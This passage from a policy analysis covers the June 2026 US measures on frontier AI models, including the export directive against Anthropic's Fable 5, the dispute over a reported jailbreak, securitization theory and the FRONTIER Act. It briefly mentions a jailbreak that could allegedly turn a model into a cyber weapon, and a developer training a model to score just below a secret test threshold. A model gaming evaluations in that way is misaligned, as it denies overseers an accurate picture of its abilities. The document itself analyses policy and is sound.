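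Leicht expects the preview to let officials informally delay a release, because an agency that dislikes a model can test it slowly. If open-weight models stay about four months behind through their developers' own efforts, a one-month wait would use up a quarter of an American developer's lead, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have used up three quarters. The wait would use up less of the lead if the developer does its own final tests in the same month, or if its rivals depend on distilling the released model.

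A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a possible gap, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It belongs to the same class as Mythos 5, whose hacking ability had already worried officials. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

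The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers also raised concerns.

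Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

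Both accounts could be partly true, since repairing a flaw and attacking it both start with finding it. The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on how much better the jailbroken Fable performed than models already on sale. An independent test could have measured this, but the government acted without publishing one.

### Is access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

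Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain, which applies to a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia.

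Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What is controlled | Whom it affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Users who get help with something already under control, such as software for cyberattacks | Arguable, but the letter names no such items |
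| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Worst, because the user receives no copy of the model |

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who read the text were more doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

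The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With much effort, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version.

The military-intelligence ground also does not explain why the directive covered friendly countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

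### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under export control.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at officials' request, not under an export directive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the process was not optimal.

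Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

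It is not clear why the government judged Fable safe enough. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Leicht says Anthropic persuaded officials by explaining its classifiers, the software that screens dangerous requests. If so, developers of open-weight models could not satisfy the government in the same way, because their users can run the models without classifiers.

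### Controlling users and stopping thieves

Much of the debate about model weights concerns the same adversaries as the directive. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). But a foreign agency can use a model as a customer or steal a copy, and each requires its own defence.

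The US government had first tried to restrict exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The list therefore had no entry for weights in June 2026, even though the government had just stopped a Canadian office from using a model over the internet.

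One stated purpose of the executive order is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but the order's instructions mostly concern defending computer systems and previewing models. They mention protecting the models only while the government has access to them. The measures against theft are in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June. It tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support.

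Control over users probably grew faster because it is easier. Lutnick could cut off foreign customers with one letter, while a data centre that can resist a leading state takes years to build. Once models could hack, ordinary access also became a security concern, even without theft. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as legitimate access gets harder, so restricting users gives foreign agencies more reason to steal the weights.

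The directive did touch on insider theft, because it locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, but it was a crude measure for that purpose. Export law does not treat citizens and permanent residents as foreign nationals, so a spy with a green card could have kept working. Rozenshtein also points out that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How far the June measures fit the theory

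The table applies the elements of securitization theory to both measures.

| Element | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who declared the threat | Trump | Lutnick |
| The threat | Cyberattacks that use advanced AI, and theft by adversaries | Use of the models by foreign military intelligence |
| What was to be protected | Government and private computer systems, intellectual property and the American lead | US national security |
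| Audience | Developers, who may decline | Anthropic, which had to comply |
| Measures | A classified threshold and an early look at models | A worldwide licence requirement, imposed without warning |

The order looks more like the routine administration the Paris School describes than an emergency measure. It gives agencies tasks and deadlines, and leaves companies free to refuse. The directive comes closer to the exceptional measures the Copenhagen School describes. "Is informed" letters are an established tool, but the department had never used one to control access to an AI model, or cited rules about a few countries to restrict every foreign national worldwide.

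The audience is the hardest element to identify. Anthropic complied but said publicly that it disagreed. Obeying an order under threat of prosecution should not count as acceptance, because almost any government could then securitize any issue. The directive had little visible support outside the government. A group of technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the controls, and Congress did not vote on them. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed them, but he belonged to the administration that had imposed them.

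It is also doubtful whether officials claimed a threat to the country's survival. Espionage by foreign armies is serious but familiar. CIA director John Ratcliffe went further by comparing the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, but he did so on the day the controls ended. The directive was clearly an emergency measure, as the strict test requires, but the evidence for the test's other conditions is weaker.

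### RUSI's three objections

RUSI accepts that developers may need to release strong models in stages and vet some users, but it predicts three harmful consequences if the way access is decided doesn't change.

It calls the first fragmentation. Each developer has its own access tiers for security researchers, some of whom do not know what kind of access they have. Governments differ too. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law, while the American preview depends on a threshold that outsiders cannot see. There is a case for keeping the NSA's tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not justify secrecy about how the government chooses trusted partners or how a rejected organization can appeal.

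The second is exclusion. Users outside the United States learned that they could lose access to a model overnight, although the suspension lasted only 18 days. Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. In Britain, defence companies including BAE Systems joined a coalition to design a national frontier model, but RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence. A cheaper response is to use Chinese open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme does with Alibaba's Qwen. If more countries do the same, US controls will have helped Chinese developers despite being meant to hold them back.

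RUSI considers capture the most serious risk. Without common rules, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and officials can shape what the developer sells. Anthropic was in a weak position in June because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after their dispute over surveillance and weapons. Other companies may need little pressure, since being a trusted partner can bring government contracts and keep competitors out.

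RUSI proposes a shared standard, with published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as trusted. Access would last for a limited time and cover only what the reviewer needs. RUSI asks whether a cyber review needs at least 30 days or whether that was simply the period the parties could agree on. The cut from 90 days after industry objected suggests the period was negotiated. RUSI concedes that standards bodies work slowly, so it would start with a common vocabulary and minimum disclosure.

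### What the state can contribute

One reason to involve the state is that intelligence agencies know about foreign attackers. A classified briefing could help a developer prepare for a particular attack instead of guessing, and the June memorandum allows for this kind of help.

The state can also act on harms that developers do not bear, such as the damage from a cyberattack on a rural hospital or small bank. Leicht says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about AI-assisted attacks. The order is meant to help such institutions by giving them access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models.

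These arguments justify sharing intelligence, reviewing models before release and requiring minimum security standards. But a ban on foreign users needs further evidence that those users pose a danger the model's safeguards cannot handle. If Anthropic is right that the June letter gave no details of the danger, the government also did not make good use of its information advantage.

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. It also notes that the order provides no new money, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the work.

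### Spreading the powers

Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that securitization will happen whatever its critics say, because the dangers are real and officials have a duty to respond to them. AI also depends on large data centres and huge investments, which a state can control much more easily than it could the printing press. Developers give in to informal requests because they fear something worse.

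Leicht expects controls to accumulate as the government overreaches and then only partly retreats. The events of June fit this pattern, since Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement but Anthropic's promises about future models remain. Leicht reports that the order led to a framework for access to frontier models, which the administration refused to publish in August.

Since he thinks securitization cannot be stopped, Leicht wants to spread its powers among several institutions:

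- Civilian agencies such as CAISI should keep a role beside the intelligence agencies, because Congress and the public can more easily see what they do.
- Congress should pass a basic law soon, before a crisis leads it to hand the executive more power in a hurry.
- Outside evaluators should become so good at testing models that officials cannot claim to be the only experts.
- Whistleblowers should have legal protection, including those who work where AI developers and the defence industry meet.

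Leicht admits that this would not stop a president determined to take control, but he thinks many officials would be glad to share a job they never wanted. The proposal also assumes the institutions would be independent of one another, which is hard to arrange when evaluators need developers' permission to see the models.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It brings in outsiders, as Leicht wanted, but it is voluntary, so it gives neither the auditors nor Congress any legal power.

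The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Leicht supports, would be binding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would make theft of a frontier model's weights a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which would close the main gap in the state laws. Large developers would have to publish a plan that covers the security of all "nonpublic" weights, a clearer term than the states' "unreleased". The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans and could use them to create the first legal minimum for weight security in the United States.

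The largest developers would also have to let independent organizations judge whether their precautions are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes this approach because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon become outdated. However, the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, would license these organizations and could revoke their licenses. The evaluators that Leicht wants as a check on the executive would thus depend on an executive department.

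According to a summary by PRIA, the bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. This power would have a clearer limit than the one Lutnick claimed, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that revealed only minor, known flaws would be unlikely to qualify.

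Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, thinks the government should be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

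In September the bill was still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would then face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders who promise to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Those committees could subpoena the Commerce Department's evidence about the Fable jailbreak and publish the parts that would not help an attacker.
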